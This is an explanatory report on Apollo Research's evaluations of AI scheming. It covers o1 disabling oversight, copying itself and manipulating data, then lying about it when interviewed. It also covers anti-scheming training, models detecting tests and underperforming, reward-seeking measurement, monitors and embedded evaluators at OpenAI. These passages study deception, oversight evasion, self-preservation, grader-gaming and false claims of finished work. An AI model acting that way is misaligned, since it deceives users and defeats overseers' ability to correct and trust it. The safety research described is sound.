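| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

The attempts were infrequent, but in follow-up interviews o1 denied what it had done or invented an explanation 99% of the time. The earlier o1-preview deceived the interviewers less often. It did so in 71% of the cases where it had manipulated data, but not about disabling oversight or copying itself. Apollo could not see o1's hidden reasoning and relied on short summaries it prompted the model to write, so the rates are more reliable than any explanation of why o1 acted as it did.

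Apollo thought these behaviours were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, though Apollo had not designed the tests to settle that. It recommended that developers monitor models' reasoning for scheming in high-stakes uses, such as automated AI research.

### The objection that the tests are artificial

OpenAI cautioned alongside these results that the scenarios were designed to elicit scheming and do not necessarily resemble typical use. Critics go further and argue that the models are only role-playing, since they were trained on many stories about evil AIs and a prompt that demands a goal at all costs invites them to act one out. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this objection and quotes Apollo's reply that a model playing an evil AI could still do real harm once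 deployed.

The reply is right about role-play, since manipulated data harms its victims whether or not the model was playing a part. But it does not address how often the behaviour occurs. If only a contrived prompt brings it out, users will rarely encounter it. The last column of the table is more useful on this point, because it shows that data manipulation fell from 19% to 6% when Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly. That instruction therefore accounted for about two thirds of the behaviour, though Apollo had still designed the test so that the model's goal conflicted with the user's.

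These results are old and concern superseded models, and later results show no consistent trend. Apollo found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on in-context scheming. A month later it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI moved from measuring scheming to trying to reduce it. They used "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information, as a stand-in for scheming, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo built training environments and led the evaluations and analysis. This time Apollo had access to the models' hidden reasoning,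 with a limit on how much it could request.

The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to read and reason about written principles before it acts. The first principle here was to take no covert actions and practise no strategic deception. Others required the model to report violations and, if it could not comply, to refuse and alert a human. The aim was for the model to avoid scheming because of the principles, not merely because it expected to be caught.

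The team tested whether the training generalized by running 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though some rare but serious failures remained.

The drop was much smaller in more ordinary conversations. In OpenAI's internal test based on conversations representative of real use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. A deceptive model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI cautions against comparing the two reductions directly, because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand the gap.

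The 31.4% figure is also a partial answer to the objection about artificial tests, because models often deceived people in realistic conversations. But pretending to have finished a job is a much simpler failure than the plots in Apollo's scenarios, and OpenAI wrote that models in use at the time had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could do significant harm. The evidence from realistic conversations therefore supports Apollo's concern about deception better than the specific fear of a model with a hidden plan.

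### Models that recognize a test

The gap may have arisen because the trained models had become better at spotting tests. To investigate this, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Awareness of being tested also rose after the training against scheming, so it probably accounts for some of the thirtyfold drop, though the experiments do not establish how much.

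Ordinary capabilities training also raised models' awareness of being evaluated, so the problem will not disappear if developers stop training against scheming. Apollo had already seen a hint of this in o1, which in 37% of scenarios pursued its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated but pursued its own goals when it believed it was deployed with little oversight.

The problem got worse over the following year. In September 2025, Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being tested, along with evidence that the model deliberately underperformed. In May 2026, it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness it had observed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It gives no reason in its summary, but in a governance paper (Apollo Research, 2026) it names Opus 4.6 among the models that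 speculated in their reasoning about being in a test. It also warns in that paper that stronger models will probably be better at concealing such awareness.

Critics of the 2024 tests thought that artificial scenarios made models look worse than they are, because the set-up pushed them towards scheming. A model can also look better than it is, if it recognizes that a scenario is artificial and behaves well for that reason. Both errors can occur in the same test, and readers cannot tell from the final rate which is larger.

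Apollo has publicly listed 16 sets of results from between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI. In the latest, on GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. Because this finding is relative, how reassuring it is depends on what Apollo knows about those older models. Meanwhile, models have become more capable. GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of whether a model could sabotage AI research, outperforming the human baselines.

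### Reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model behaves well in a test because it shares its developers' aims or because it has learned what graders reward. The two cases look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

The researchers set out to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, that describe a world where the belief is true. The documents covered what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not just imitate an example. The researchers could not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a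 capable model may recognize the trick and act as it thinks an evaluator would like.

Early attempts failed for an instructive reason. When a model learned that one party liked a certain style of code, it often concluded that everyone else liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore put two parties in conflict. In one version of the world the grader prefers a feature, for example double quotation marks, and the users prefer the alternative. In the other version the preferences are swapped. If *a* is the rate at which the model uses the feature in the first world and *b* the rate in the second, the measure is

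Δ = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)).

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The measure uses the logarithms of the odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so plain percentages would understate the effect. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party each time.

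They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the job only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents it was given said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Without any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87% of the time.

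Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests for reward.

These results don't show how often released models seek reward. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. But the study comes close to something Apollo had failed to do on its own. In its first year, Apollo set out to show, from start to finish, how training on outcomes could make a model deceptive, but it found the project far too large and cut it down drastically. With versions of a real model from OpenAI, it could at least observe how one worrying trait increased.

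*Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to study why reward-seeking grows, and when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. The hypothesis is that varied training favours such reasoning, because a habit may work in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards works in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. If the hypothesis also holds for real models, developers cannot expect to remove reward-seeking just by adding more kinds of training tasks.

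### Governance and monitoring

Apollo's governance team began by explaining the technical work to officials. In its first year it answered requests for information from US, Singaporean and UN bodies and met congressional staff in Washington. By May 2026 it was focusing on AI systems that automate AI research and might improve themselves. In September 2026 Apollo published an account of Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate, where he argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Apollo had become a company in January 2026, and its monitoring team built Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents in real time, puts guardrails on them and lets users follow what all their agents are doing. Apollo's monitoring work also covers AI companies' own safeguards. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*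 (Jotautaitė, 2026) proposes six claims that outsiders should test at these companies, to find out whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and whether the company would disclose it.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

By autumn 2026 Apollo had concluded that testing a finished model shortly before release was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public sees it; many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model; and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo's main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argued that testing the final version could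 not have caught it.

Such incidents also weaken the claim that dangerous behaviour appears only in contrived tests, although an agent can do damage without any hidden plan.

After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's arrangement, in which six staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.

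The team is to check four claims, which Apollo had set out in October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This target is narrower than "scheming", a word people had used for many different things. It also covers training, in the first claim, and real use, in the third, both of which a test on a finished model misses.

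The access is also narrower. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized both limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), arguing that employees point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

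Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI had agreed to it voluntarily, but judged that it falls short of Altman's promise.

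It also falls short of the employee-level access that Apollo had called necessary in September. The limits probably affect the third claim most, because showing that something never happened inside a company takes wide access to records and people. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's protection against this is its right to explain the limits publicly, including which questions it could not assess. If the four months began with the announcement, the pilot will end in mid-March 2027.
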